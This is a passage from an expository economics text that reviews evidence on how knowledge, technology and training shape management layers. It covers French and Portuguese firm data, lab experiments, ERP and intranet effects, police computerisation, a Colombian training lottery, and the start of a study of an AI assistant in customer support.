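*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) uses reports that French manufacturers had to file between 2002 and 2007. The sample has 72,000 to 78,000 firms a year and covers 90 percent of the sector's value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services).

They sorted employees into four layers by official occupation code. Directors and salaried owners are at the top, followed by senior staff such as heads of purchasing, and then supervisors and technicians. Clerks and manual workers share the lowest layer because they earned about the same. A firm counts as having a layer if it employs anyone there for even an hour in the year. Median hourly pay, including payroll taxes, was about €58 for directors, €38 for senior staff, €23 for supervisors and €16 for the lowest layer.

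The 82 percent of firms that had a bottom layer and no gaps in the layers above it produced 97 percent of the value added. In about 80 percent of firms with four layers, each layer was paid more than the one below. Only 57 percent of all four-layer firms were shaped like a pyramid, with at least as many hours of work in each layer as in the one above.

When firms grew without adding a layer, pay rose in every layer, as predicted. In firms with four layers, a 10 percent increase in value added came with a pay increase of 1.7 percent at the bottom and 2.2 percent at the top. Firms that shared profits with their staff could show the same pattern, so this result is only weak evidence for the knowledge account.

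The table shows what happened to average pay when firms added or dropped a layer, compared with the general trend in pay.

| Number of layers | Lowest layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | −12% | | |
| From 2 to 3 | −5% | −23% | |
| From 3 to 4 | −2% | −6% | −18% |
| From 2 to 1 | +18% | | |
| From 3 to 2 | +6% | +28% | |
| From 4 to 3 | +1% | +4% | +14% |

Every change is in the predicted direction, and the highest existing layer changes most, as in the worked example. These reorganisations are common, with nearly 13 percent of firms adding a layer from one year to the next. These firms accounted for 40 percent of the total change in value added.

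The figures could be misleading if firms merely changed job titles. Suppose nine workers earn €16 an hour and a tenth earns €25. If the firm starts calling the tenth a supervisor, it gains a layer and average pay in the lowest layer falls by 5 percent, although nobody's pay or knowledge has changed. Caliendo and colleagues therefore ignored titles and compared all the wages in each firm before and after it added a layer. Relabelling would leave these wages unchanged, but those in the lower part of the range fell. Relabelling therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still account for some of the falls in the table.

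Firms that added a layer promoted or dismissed some of the best-paid people in an existing layer and hired people who earned less than those who had left. Those who stayed usually earned about the same as before. Under almost any theory, promoting the best worker lowers average pay in the layer she leaves, so the hiring is better evidence. Firms that grew without adding a layer hired people who earned more than the existing average.

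Pay is only an indirect measure of knowledge, so Caliendo and colleagues also estimated employees' education and experience. When firms added a layer, average experience fell in all the existing layers, by about 17 percent in the second layer of firms going from two layers to three. Education barely changed. The researchers suggest that schooling prepares people for common problems and experience for rare ones, which would fit the theory. However, the firms' records contained neither measure, so the researchers inferred both from age, occupation and hourly pay, using a separate survey. The estimates are therefore not independent of the pay data they are supposed to explain.

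### The prediction that failed

If workers know less after a reorganisation, they should ask more questions, so each manager should be able to support fewer workers. In the worked example, the number of workers for each person in the second layer falls from 23 to eight. But in French firms that went from two layers to three, that number rose by about 19 percent on average. When firms went from three layers to four, the spans between existing layers also widened, by 6 to 12 percent.

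Caliendo and colleagues mention this in a footnote and offer three possible reasons. A firm may also have grown within its old structure during the same year, which should widen spans. It may need longer to find experienced managers than to find workers. Or communication may have become easier as the firm reorganised. Any of these could be right, but the failure matters because the theory explains layers by the questions people ask. The French results support the theory's account of pay much better than its account of managers' time.

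The evidence for one prediction about numbers is also weaker than it looks. The theory says that every existing layer should grow when a firm adds a new one, and the researchers measured each layer's hours relative to hours in the top layer. This ratio roughly quadrupled in firms that added layers, but total hours rose by only 4 percent, so most of the increase must come from dividing by the hours of a new and much smaller top layer.

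### Does an extra layer make a firm more productive?

Portuguese records also include the quantities that manufacturers sold, so researchers can separate the firms' efficiency from their prices. *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (Caliendo, Mion and colleagues 2019, published in 2020) uses data for 1995 to 2005. Portuguese law requires employers to classify every worker by the difficulty and responsibility of the job, and the researchers grouped these categories into a layer of workers and up to three layers of managers. About 12 percent of firms added a layer in a given year. Pay in the existing layers followed the French pattern, apart from some statistically insignificant results for firms that started with no managers.

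The theory predicts that a new layer raises *quantity productivity*, the amount a firm produces from given inputs, but lowers *revenue productivity*, the value of what it produces from them. For example, a firm spends €80 on labour and materials to make 100 units, which it sells for €1 each. It adds a layer once a larger operation would be just as profitable. It then makes 130 units for €100, but has to cut the price to about 92 cents to sell them all, so it brings in €120. It still has €20 left for fixed costs and profit. For each euro it spends on labour and materials, it now makes 4 percent more units but brings in 4 percent less revenue.

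Caliendo and colleagues found both effects, estimating that adding a layer raises quantity productivity by about 6 percent and lowers revenue productivity by about 3 percent. They predicted changes in layers largely from each firm's circumstances in earlier years, to separate the effect of reorganising from that of whatever prompted it.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. An earlier version of *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* put them at 8 and −7 percent. The 6 percent figure comes from an estimate that combines firms that added layers, dropped them or did neither. The separate estimates were 3.7 percent for firms that added a layer and 5.2 percent for firms that dropped one.

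Another test came after China joined the World Trade Organization, when the European Union removed quotas on Chinese textiles and many Portuguese firms suddenly faced more competition. One maker of knitted pullovers went from 37 employees to ten and dismissed all three of its managers. It sold half as much at prices 35 percent higher. Its quantity productivity halved, while its revenue productivity rose by 10 percent. Median pay rose by 3 percent among the remaining workers, by 33 percent in the layer above them and by 73 percent in the layer above that.

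Caliendo and colleagues used the quotas to predict which textile firms would reorganise, and estimated that losing a layer cut quantity productivity by 14 percent. Their estimate of the effect on revenue productivity was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This method assumes that the quotas affected productivity only by changing the number of layers. But a firm that loses half its sales may also have idle machines, which would make it less productive however many managers it had.

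Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show that managers' knowledge is the reason layers help. The researchers point out that the same reasoning applies to other investments a firm has to make all at once. A new factory could also lower a growing firm's costs and lead it to cut its prices.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. Caliendo and colleagues cite a 2013 study of Sweden by Tåg and a 2015 study of Denmark by Friedrich, which also identified layers from occupations. They also cite a 2019 study by Garcia and Voigtländer, who found that new exporters in Chile became more productive when measured by quantity, and less so when measured by revenue. That fits the theory but is only indirect evidence about layers. Rossi-Hansberg helped build the model and co-wrote both the French and Portuguese studies, so independent tests would be especially valuable. In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg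 said that early evidence had confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That seems fair for pay but overstated for spans of control.

### Can people find the best arrangement?

Klockmann and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which they could set the best arrangement themselves, whereas nobody knows what it would have been for the pullover firm. Their 56 groups, all students in Frankfurt, dealt with "orange" and "silver" problems. The colours were only labels, and anyone who had chosen to learn a colour solved its problems automatically. Each worker faced 100 problems, and each solved problem earned 10 points. For each worker who asked for help, the group lost 25 points, however many problems she needed help with.

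In half the groups, 55 of every 100 problems were orange. Three workers who knew orange could solve 165 problems, worth 1,650 points. Two such workers and a manager who knew silver could solve all 200 of the workers' problems, worth 1,950 points after deducting the charge for two requests. In the other groups, 75 of every 100 problems were orange, so three workers earned 2,250 points, while two workers and a manager still earned 1,950.

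As described earlier, most groups had found the better arrangement by the twentieth round, but fewer settled on it. Of the groups that needed a manager, 46 percent kept the right arrangement throughout the last five rounds, compared with 61 percent of the groups that didn't need one. Most of the rest kept changing or had some detail wrong, such as a worker asking for help when there was no manager.

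Groups didn't find it noticeably harder to reach the arrangement with a manager than the one without. Klockmann and colleagues had expected them to, because members had to agree on who would take the job without talking. They concluded that some groups failed because they misunderstood what would pay best. In the groups that wrongly had a manager, she could have earned more for everyone by becoming a worker, even if no one else changed what they did. Yet most members of these groups seemed satisfied. Among those who wrongly did without a manager, 45 percent said they had wanted a safe return.

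This evidence comes from very few people, since only two groups persistently had an unnecessary manager and about four persistently lacked a manager they needed. The stakes were also small, because the better arrangement was worth only €1.50 more to each participant. The experiment does show that people can end up with the wrong number of managers and feel no need to change. That is a problem for studies of real firms, which usually assume a firm's structure suits its circumstances.

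### Supervision

Firms could have layers for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. One old explanation is that managers make sure people work. In a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, a firm discourages slacking by paying people more than they could earn elsewhere, so they have something to lose if a supervisor catches them. Suppose slacking for a day is worth €10 to a worker. If she has a one in five chance of losing her job for it, the job must be worth at least €50 more to her than the alternative. If closer supervision raises that chance to one in two, €20 is enough, so the firm can pay her less.

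Supervision could also explain why pay falls when a firm adds managers, provided each manager has fewer people to watch. Caliendo and colleagues note that both the supervision model and a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian imply lower pay with narrower spans, but that neither describes how a growing firm reorganises. In France, pay fell while spans between existing layers widened, which is hard to reconcile with either the supervision or the knowledge account.

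The two accounts differ on who should fill the jobs. A firm that supervises more closely can pay the same kind of people less, whereas a firm with more experts to ask can hire people who know less. The fall in experience favours the knowledge account, although the researchers inferred experience partly from pay. A cleaner test would be to train workers and see whether the firm still needs as many managers. If managers mainly answer questions, it should need fewer, but if they mainly watch for slacking, training should make little difference. A later section describes an experiment that comes closer to this test.

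Oliver Williamson's 1967 theory of *loss of control* explains why firms can't grow without limit. If each layer carries out 90 percent of what the layer above intends, a firm with three layers below the boss carries out 73 percent of her intentions. On its own, this loss would make a firm less efficient with each extra layer, yet quantity productivity rose in the Portuguese firms that added one. But those firms presumably reorganised because they expected to gain, so a larger benefit could have outweighed some loss of control.

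### Handling information and coordinating work

In another group of theories, managers process information. Suppose it takes a minute to add each figure to a total. One clerk needs 64 minutes for 64 figures, but eight clerks can each add eight figures in eight minutes, and a ninth can add up their totals in another eight. In 1993 Roy Radner studied the best ways to arrange such work, and in 1994 Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont added the benefits of specialising.

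The clerks pass up a summary of everything they receive, whereas workers in a knowledge hierarchy pass up only the problems they can't solve. Records of what managers receive could therefore distinguish the two explanations, but the French and Portuguese data don't include such records. The data show that people in higher layers earn much more, and about half of the variation in pay within French firms is between layers. The simplest version of the information account doesn't explain the higher pay, because the ninth clerk needs no more skill than the other eight. It would need to add that some managers process information better than others.

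Firms may also need managers to make separate pieces of work fit together. Libgober (2026), in *Organization Design for Complex Worlds*, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Different groups studied different properties of plutonium, and their findings affected how others had to assemble the bomb. The project's leaders had to combine this knowledge, even when everyone could solve their own problems.

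In Libgober's model, each worker tries to adapt to local conditions while headquarters, which has limited attention, tries to track what each team is doing. With larger teams, headquarters has fewer teams to follow, but workers find it harder to adapt because they depend on more colleagues. When headquarters has more attention, it therefore chooses smaller teams. In Garicano's model, by contrast, solvers who answer questions faster have slightly wider spans. This effect is so small that the difference is hard to use to test one model against the other.

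A better test would compare firms whose problems are equally hard but whose parts depend on each other to different degrees. A chain of repair shops needs experts but little coordination, so the knowledge account predicts several layers and the coordination account predicts few. Neither the French nor the Portuguese study made this comparison, and Libgober's paper is purely theoretical.

### Authority and power

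Workers also go to managers for permission. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever actually makes the decision. A boss who knows little about a project will usually approve what her subordinate proposes. If she learns more about it, she can overrule him when their interests differ, but he then has less reason to look for good projects. She may therefore do better not to interfere, or to have so many subordinates that she can't interfere with all of them.

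We need to know whether workers still have to ask when they already know the answer. A machinist who knows that the bars need heat treatment may have to get the foreman's signature because the treatment costs money. Teaching her more metallurgy wouldn't save him any time. Occupation and pay records can't distinguish her request from a real question, so the tests in France and Portugal don't show how many referrals are of this kind. Studies of technology, covered in the next section, are more informative because some of them include data on who makes which decisions.

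The most critical view is that hierarchy mainly serves the people at the top. *Hierarchies, Knowledge, and Power Inside Organizations* draws on a literature that includes Stephen Marglin's 1974 article on what bosses do. Marglin argued that early capitalists divided work into narrow tasks to make themselves indispensable, because workers who could make and sell the whole product wouldn't have needed them. On this view, workers depend on their superiors' knowledge because the superiors have arranged the work that way. The historian David Landes disputed Marglin's argument in a 1986 reply.

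If that is right, firms should keep workers ignorant even when teaching them would be cheap and would raise output, whereas the knowledge account predicts that firms will teach workers more when learning gets cheaper. The rise in productivity when Portuguese firms added layers counts against the idea that managers contribute nothing. It doesn't show which account is right, because the researchers measured labour by what firms spent on it and so couldn't tell whether people produced more because they had better help or were made to work harder.

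Small pieces of evidence point both ways. Klockmann and colleagues found that a preference for being the manager didn't affect what their participants did. But their managers couldn't give orders and earned the same as everyone else, so they had little power to enjoy. In France, when firms with one or two layers shrank without dropping a layer, pay at the very top rose while most other pay fell. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that owners and top managers may have been taking money out before the firm closed.

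## Did computers and networks change firms in opposite directions?

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that economists had been treating two technologies as one. Information technology makes it easier to find things out, so it should move decisions down the hierarchy. Their example is nurses, who have gained discretion because better access to information lets them diagnose and treat many complaints that used to need a doctor. Communication technology makes it easier to ask someone else, so it should move decisions up. Here their example is the ambassador, who a century ago could decide matters of war and peace in a distant country because he couldn't wait for instructions from home. Now that ministers can reach him at any hour, he attends many events and makes few major decisions.

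The two jobs are only illustrations, and changes in the law on what nurses may do presumably mattered too. But Bloom and colleagues also tested the idea on about 950 manufacturers. Unlike the researchers in the French and Portuguese studies, they asked managers who makes which decisions.

Most earlier studies measured technology by counting computers or adding up what firms spent on them. But a plant manager can use a computer either to look up stock levels and decide alone or to send a question to headquarters, and the effects of these two uses may cancel out. In this study, planning software is associated with an increase in plant managers' discretion of 0.19 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much firms differ), and an internal network with a decrease of the same size. Managers at a firm with both would therefore have about as much discretion as managers at a firm with neither.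 The number of computers per employee has no clear relationship with discretion, so a researcher who had only that number might conclude that technology makes no difference.

### A model with two levels

The study uses a simplified version of Garicano's model, with one layer of workers and one of managers. Somebody must solve every problem, managers know everything, and wages don't change. If a manager's day costs M, including both her wage and her learning, the firm does best when

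c = f(z) · h · M

This is the earlier rule for how much a worker should learn, except that a referral now costs hM. Cheaper communication still reduces worker discretion, and cheaper learning still increases it. Cheaper learning also reduces M, but by a smaller proportion, because part of M is the manager's wage.

The span of control is 1/(h[1 − F(z)]). Cheaper learning still widens it, but faster communication can now widen or narrow it. Suppose problems range from 0 to 1 and become steadily rarer, with f(z) = 2(1 − z), and a manager's daily wage is worth 0.7 of a finished job.

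| Case | Solved by workers | Span |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3, h = 0.5 | 91% | 22 |
| Cheaper communication: h = 0.25 | 64% | 11 |
| Cheaper learning: c = 0.15 | 97% | 64 |

Here halving h makes workers ask for help four times as often, so the span halves. With the exponential distribution in an earlier section, the span rose slightly. Because the effect on span depends on the distribution, data on discretion are a better test of the effects of communication technology than data on spans.

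The same reasoning applies one level up, with the plant manager in the worker's place and headquarters in the manager's. Bloom and colleagues assume that workers and plant managers divide production decisions, while plant managers and headquarters divide decisions about investment, hiring, new products and marketing.

### Who decides, and with what technology

In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers, and 45 percent of the firms they contacted took part. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. Bloom and colleagues could match about 950 of the firms with data on technology. These firms were in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and the median plant had 153 employees.

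Four questions measured the plant manager's discretion:

- How much could the plant invest without approval from headquarters?
- What agreement did it need to hire a permanent shop-floor worker?
- Where did the firm decide on new products?
- How much of sales and marketing did the plant run?

The interviewers also asked whether managers or workers set the pace of work, and which of them allocated tasks. Workers mostly controlled both in only 8 percent of firms. They also asked how many people reported directly to the plant manager, and the typical answer was six or seven.

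The data on technology came from Harte-Hanks, a company that surveys plants and sells the results to computer suppliers. Bloom and colleagues chose three technologies:

- *Enterprise resource planning* (ERP) software puts a firm's records on stocks, orders, production and finance into one system. If a fire closes a supplier of filters to an exhaust factory, the plant manager can see which orders are at risk, reschedule them and find another supplier.
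- *Computer-aided design and manufacturing* (CAD/CAM) software lets a production team design a part and program the machines that make it, with less help from engineers at headquarters.
- *Intranets* are internal networks, which the study identified from leased lines and similar private data links between sites.

ERP could also count as communication technology, since it lets headquarters see the same records as the plant. To check this, Bloom and colleagues had questions added to a survey of 431 German and Polish firms. About three-quarters of respondents agreed that ERP gave top managers more and better information, while only about a third agreed that it sped up communication from top managers to employees.

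The table shows the main results, after allowing for country, industry, size, education and several other differences between firms. An asterisk marks estimates statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Technology | Outcome | Predicted | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager's discretion | Up | +0.19 standard deviations* |
| Intranet | Plant manager's discretion | Down | −0.19 standard deviations* |
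| CAD/CAM | Chance that workers control pace and tasks | Up | +10 percentage points* |
| Intranet | Chance that workers control pace and tasks | Down | −4 percentage points |
| CAD/CAM | Plant manager's span | Up | +28%* |
| Intranet | Plant manager's span | Either | −2% |
| ERP | Chance that the firm has several plants | Up | +12 percentage points* |
| Intranet | Chance that the firm has several plants | Either | +13 percentage points* |

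The results for plant managers' discretion are the most convincing, because the estimates for ERP and intranets have opposite signs and both grow in size when the researchers include the two technologies together. Firms with ERP are also more likely to have an intranet, so if modern or well-run firms generally delegated more, that would make both estimates positive.

The differences are modest, though. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if ERP became 60 percent more common, plant managers' discretion would rise by only 0.04 of a standard deviation. Sixty percent was roughly the gap between Europe and the United States in computing and communications equipment per hour worked. Bloom and colleagues regard the increase in discretion as substantial, because the share of college graduates would have to rise by 38 percent to have the same effect.

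The results on spans are weaker than they look. Only about 3 percent of the sample used CAD/CAM, so the estimates for it depend on the equivalent of roughly 20 firms. A plant manager with 153 employees and seven direct reports probably manages department heads, not machinists, so if machinists ask fewer questions, that mostly saves their supervisors time. The number of plants is a poor measure of headquarters' span too, because a firm with several plants needs a network and a common database more in the first place.

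The full version of the model also makes two less-discussed predictions about ERP. If software makes managers cheaper to train, workers should rely on them more, so worker discretion and the plant manager's span should both fall. Neither estimate (+0.3 percentage points for discretion and +5 percent for span) was distinguishable from zero, so the results don't support or refute the model.

### Two attempts to show cause and effect

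Firms choose their own technology, and a plant manager who already makes the big decisions may demand better software. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for *instruments*, circumstances that affect whether a firm adopts a technology but are otherwise unrelated to who makes its decisions.

For ERP, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest seller of ERP software, was founded in 1972. New technology tends to spread to nearby firms first. Among 161 firms in continental Europe that didn't belong to multinationals, doubling the distance lowered the chance of having ERP by about 16 percentage points. (The paper reports 24 points for a doubling, but its estimate implies that drop for a distance about 2.7 times as great.) Firms further away also gave their plant managers less discretion.

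This shows that ERP increases discretion only if firms near Walldorf don't delegate more for some other reason. Comparing firms within the same country rules out national differences but not regional ones. In Italy, for example, the firms furthest from Walldorf are in the south, where people tend to trust each other less. Bloom and colleagues had found in other work that firms delegate more where trust is higher. Their checks make a regional explanation somewhat less likely. Distance predicted the use of SAP's software but not of its competitors', and it didn't predict firm size, education or the use of intranets. The result also held when they controlled for regional income and population. But with 161 firms, they could easily have missed a moderate difference between regions.

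To study intranets, Bloom and colleagues used the price of a leased line, which varied greatly between countries because some governments had opened their telephone markets to competition much sooner than others. Poland and Sweden differ in many ways besides line prices, so the study compares industries that rely heavily on networks with those that don't. If expensive lines keep decisions in the plant, plant managers in network-heavy industries should have more discretion, relative to those in other industries, in Poland, where lines cost more, than in Sweden. They found this pattern across 908 firms.

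The comparison could mislead if countries with expensive lines differ in some other way that affects the same industries, such as a shortage of experienced managers at headquarters or weak competition in other markets. Cheap lines might also encourage firms to install ERP, which runs over the same links between sites. But that would increase discretion and hide some of the centralising effect of networks, so it can't explain the result.

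A more serious problem is that both instruments predict adoption rather weakly. Economists often look for an F-statistic of at least 10 as a sign that an instrument predicts adoption well enough to give reliable results. The published estimates imply about 5 for distance from Walldorf and 3 for line prices. The estimated effects are also implausibly large, at +1.9 standard deviations for ERP and −2.8 for intranets, which is ten to fifteen times the size of the effects in the simple comparisons. An effect of 1.9 would move an average plant manager above about 97 percent of others. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring technology make the simple comparisons too small, and that decentralised firms may find it harder to agree on a common system. Both explanations are possible, but the instruments support the direction of the effects much better than their size. The study has no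 instrument for CAD/CAM.

### Could something other than knowledge explain it?

Several other theories link technology to who makes decisions. If technology helps plants coordinate directly with each other, both ERP and intranets should increase plant managers' discretion. If headquarters delegates mainly because it lacks information about the plants, both should reduce that discretion. If software automates routine tasks, CAD/CAM should leave workers fewer decisions. None of these theories on its own predicts the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found.

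A combination of coordination and monitoring might explain the opposite effects. ERP could help plants coordinate, while leased lines help headquarters monitor them. Bloom and colleagues tested for coordination by comparing multinationals with domestic firms, and firms in several industries with firms in one, but the effects of technology were no clearer where coordination should matter most. Accounting for managers' bonuses also made little difference.

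The survey also can't distinguish requests for permission from requests for help. The results show that decisions move in the directions the theory predicts, but not that people consult headquarters because they lack answers.

Evidence from American trucking shows more clearly that technology can affect firms through supervision. Between 1987 and 1997, many trucks got on-board computers. Some only recorded how people drove, and others also helped dispatchers assign trucks to jobs. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* found that the features that improved drivers' incentives led shippers to use their own trucks more, while the features that improved dispatch led them to hire outside carriers more. As with ERP and intranets, a study that only counted devices would have combined two opposite effects. But these effects concern truck ownership rather than who knows how to solve problems.

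Baker and Hubbard (2000) found in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* that on-board computers made drivers less likely to own their trucks, especially on long hauls. Drivers who didn't own their trucks also drove better with the computers than without them. Owning a truck gives a driver a reason to look after it, but a firm that can see how he drives has less need for that incentive. Drivers haven't learned anything new and don't ask for more help, so the supervision account explains this change better than the knowledge account.

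### More computers and more specialists in the police

Police work involves looking up a lot of information, so easier access to it should matter there too. In *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Garicano and Heaton (2007) followed US police departments from 1987 to 2003. The share using computers rose from less than a fifth to more than nine-tenths over that period. Departments that computerised more also trained their officers more, were more likely to require recruits to have attended college, and had more special units, such as gang units.

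Garicano and Heaton think officers needed most of the extra training to learn to use the new devices, so it may not support the prediction that people learn more when learning is easier. Their measure of computer use also combines dispatch with searches of criminal records, so it has the same drawback as counting computers in a factory. Special units may have grown because officers could refer problems to specialists more easily, but the data don't show who asked whom for help.

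Computers alone didn't help the police solve more crimes. Departments that kept records by computer reported 10 percent more offences, mainly crimes such as theft that often go unrecorded, which made them look less effective than before. The share of crimes solved was 2.2 percentage points higher in departments that combined computers with Compstat, a set of practices that began in New York. Commanders used up-to-date crime maps to deploy officers and held middle managers to account in frequent meetings. Better-run departments may have been more likely to adopt Compstat, so the 2.2-point figure probably overstates the effect. Even so, the finding suggests that a firm may not gain from easier access to information if it leaves everyone's job unchanged.

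### Why large American firms became flatter

In 2006, Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf reported that large US firms had been removing layers between the chief executive and division managers. They used a confidential pay survey of more than 300 firms from 1986 to 1999. Among the manufacturers, the average number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.5 to 7, while the average number of positions between the chief executive and a division manager fell from about 1.5 to 1. Cheaper information is an obvious possible cause, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg used it to explain the flatter firms of the 1980s and early 1990s.

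Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, tested a different explanation, that competition flattens firms. In 1989, the United States and Canada began to abolish tariffs on each other's goods, after supporters of free trade narrowly won a Canadian election. American firms in industries with high tariffs suddenly faced much more Canadian competition, while firms in industries with low tariffs saw little change. Computers were getting cheaper for both groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

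Firms that lost more protection flattened more. For a firm with the average tariff of 4 percent, the agreement increased the number of people reporting to the chief executive by 6 percent and reduced the number of positions above each division manager by 11 percent. In a firm with six divisions and one position between each division manager and the chief executive, that means roughly one division manager would now report directly to the chief executive. The change didn't begin the year before the agreement, as it might have if these firms had been flattening anyway. New opportunities to export to Canada had, if anything, the opposite effect, so import competition seems to have caused the flattening.

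This one agreement accounts for about an eighth of the increase in the chief executive's span and somewhat over a quarter of the reduction in layers. Other sources of competition may have contributed too, but that still leaves much for technology and other causes to explain.

Guadalupe and Wulf also checked whether flattening followed investment in technology. Industries that invested more in communication technology had more layers, as the knowledge account predicts. Total investment in information technology, including communications, had no clear relationship with the number of layers. These figures cover broad industries rather than individual firms, so they are a rough check at best. Still, they count against the common assumption that email and networks flatten firms by making middle managers unnecessary.

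The pay survey covers only the top of each firm, so it can't show whether machinists or foremen gained any discretion. Even for division managers, moving closer to the chief executive could mean more freedom or more interference. Guadalupe and Wulf think more freedom is more likely, because division managers' pay rose after the trade agreement, which may reflect greater responsibility.

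## What happens to managers when workers need less help?

If managers mainly answer questions, teaching workers more should free up some of their managers' time. The studies of layers and technology couldn't isolate this effect because the firms were also changing in other ways. A better test would be to train randomly chosen workers, change nothing else, and measure how many questions reach managers and how much work managers get done.

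A Colombian government agency did almost exactly this in 2018. It carries out investigations and oversight, and had 526 frontline workers and 129 managers. The agency expected its cases to become more numerous and less routine, but could afford to train only 63 people, so it chose them by lottery. They spent 120 hours in class over 16 weeks, mostly on legal analysis, legal writing and the subject matter of their own division. *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations* (Espinosa and Stanton, 2022; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026) compares the agency's records for April to June 2018 with those for the same months of 2019.

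The agency suits the test because its managers have work of their own, such as planning investigations and auditing case reports. A separate unit sets everyone weekly goals and scores the results, and managers get no credit for what their subordinates achieve. Time spent answering questions should therefore lower a manager's own score.

| Group | People | Average score before | Average score after |
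|---|---|---|---|
| Trained frontline workers | 63 | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| Untrained frontline workers | 463 | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Managers | 129 | 70.8% | 73.0% |

Trained workers' output rose by about 10 percent, and they sent managers 74 percent fewer emails than a year earlier. Because other workers also sent fewer emails that year, Espinosa and Stanton estimate that the training itself reduced emails by 62 percent.

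The researchers couldn't read the emails, so they surveyed people about why they sent them. In a 2020 survey, three-quarters of frontline workers said they contacted superiors mainly to get help. A smaller survey in 2024 found that about half of emails concerned help and 30 percent asked for authorisation. If the 2024 proportions also held for emails to managers in 2018, trained workers must have asked for authorisation less often too, because eliminating every request for help would have cut their emails by only about half. Part of the reduction in managers' workload may therefore have come from fewer requests for authorisation.

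The results are harder to explain if managers mainly watch for slacking, because the agency kept the same managers and formal structure, and 85 percent of the workers surveyed said supervision hadn't changed.

Some trained workers also began to act as informal foremen, though their titles had not changed. Untrained workers in the lowest pay band started emailing trained workers in the band above for help. This help barely improved the untrained workers' scores, but it probably spared managers some more questions.

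### How much of the managers' gain came from training?

The lottery picked workers rather than managers, and every manager had some contact with the winners, so there was no untouched group of managers for comparison. Espinosa and Stanton compared managers by how much email they had received, before the programme, from the workers who were later trained. Scores rose by 5.5 points among the quarter of managers who had received the most email and hardly changed among the quarter who had received the least.

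The estimated effect depends on the measure of contact. The number of emails gives an estimate that training raised the average manager's score by 3 to 5 points. That is more than the actual rise of 2.2 points, so it can be right only if scores would have fallen without training. It may be too high, because a manager who had an unusually busy spring in 2018 would have recovered anyway. The trained workers' share of each manager's email gives an estimate of 0.8 to 1.6 points, which may be too low because the share is a noisy measure of who relies on whom. Espinosa and Stanton mostly assume 1 point.

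The study's other figures allow a rough check. Trained workers had sent about 12 percent of the frontline emails that managers received, so a 62 percent cut in their emails reduces a manager's total by about 7.5 percent. Before the programme, a manager's score was about 0.9 percent lower in weeks with 10 percent more email. On that basis, training would have raised managers' scores by only half a point. But if managers missed 29 percent of their goals solely because they were answering questions, reducing that work by 7.5 percent would raise scores by 2.2 points. A gain of one point looks reasonable, though the data would also fit half or double that.

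### What this does to the return on training

To compare the managers' gain with the workers', Espinosa and Stanton needed to know what each kind of work is worth to the agency. They adapted Garicano's model in two ways. Managers divide their time between questions and their own tasks, and a question now costs time on both sides. Managers' scores stand for the share of time left after answering questions. Output is then

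Q = (n₁φ)^a · (nₘS)^b

where n₁ and nₘ are the numbers of frontline workers and managers, and φ and S are their average scores. The exponents a and b measure how much each kind of work matters.

Nobody observes a and b directly, so Espinosa and Stanton inferred them by assuming that, before the programme, the agency had chosen its staff numbers and knowledge to produce its output as cheaply as possible. On that assumption, if the agency employed many well-paid managers, their work must have been worth the money. The estimates are about 0.30 for a and 0.53 for b, which means that output rises by about 0.30 percent when frontline work increases by 1 percent, and by about 0.53 percent when managers' own work does.

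With these weights, and a 1-point gain for managers, the programme raised the agency's output by about 1.2 percent, and managers account for 45 percent of the increase. If training caused the whole 2.2-point rise, output grew by about 2.5 percent and managers account for 74 percent.

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a similar course and the trainees' extra output is worth $80,000. If that is only 55 percent of the benefit, the full benefit is about $145,000, and the course was a good investment. A firm that counted only the trainees' output would conclude that the course lost money. In the Colombian case, Espinosa and Stanton calculate that without the managers' gain, the agency would have had to train 1.9 times as many people, or about 120 instead of 63, to produce as much.

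The 45 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption about costs, which is a strong one for a government body with a fixed pay scale and very little hiring. The model also implies that fifteen days of classroom training raised the share of tasks frontline workers could handle without help from about 20 percent to 70 percent, a remarkably large gain for such a short course. In the model's favour, it implies a 58 percent fall in trained workers' requests to managers, which is close to the fall in emails.

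The agency's managers also don't fit Garicano's result that everybody should either produce or solve problems full-time. Espinosa and Stanton suggest that queues could explain this, because a manager needs some spare time to answer promptly and can fill it with work she can interrupt when somebody needs her.

### An AI assistant in customer support

Software can also give workers knowledge they would otherwise have to get from someone else. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

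The assistant used a version of OpenAI's GPT language model. The company introduced it mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT. Its developers trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and they ignored more than half of them.

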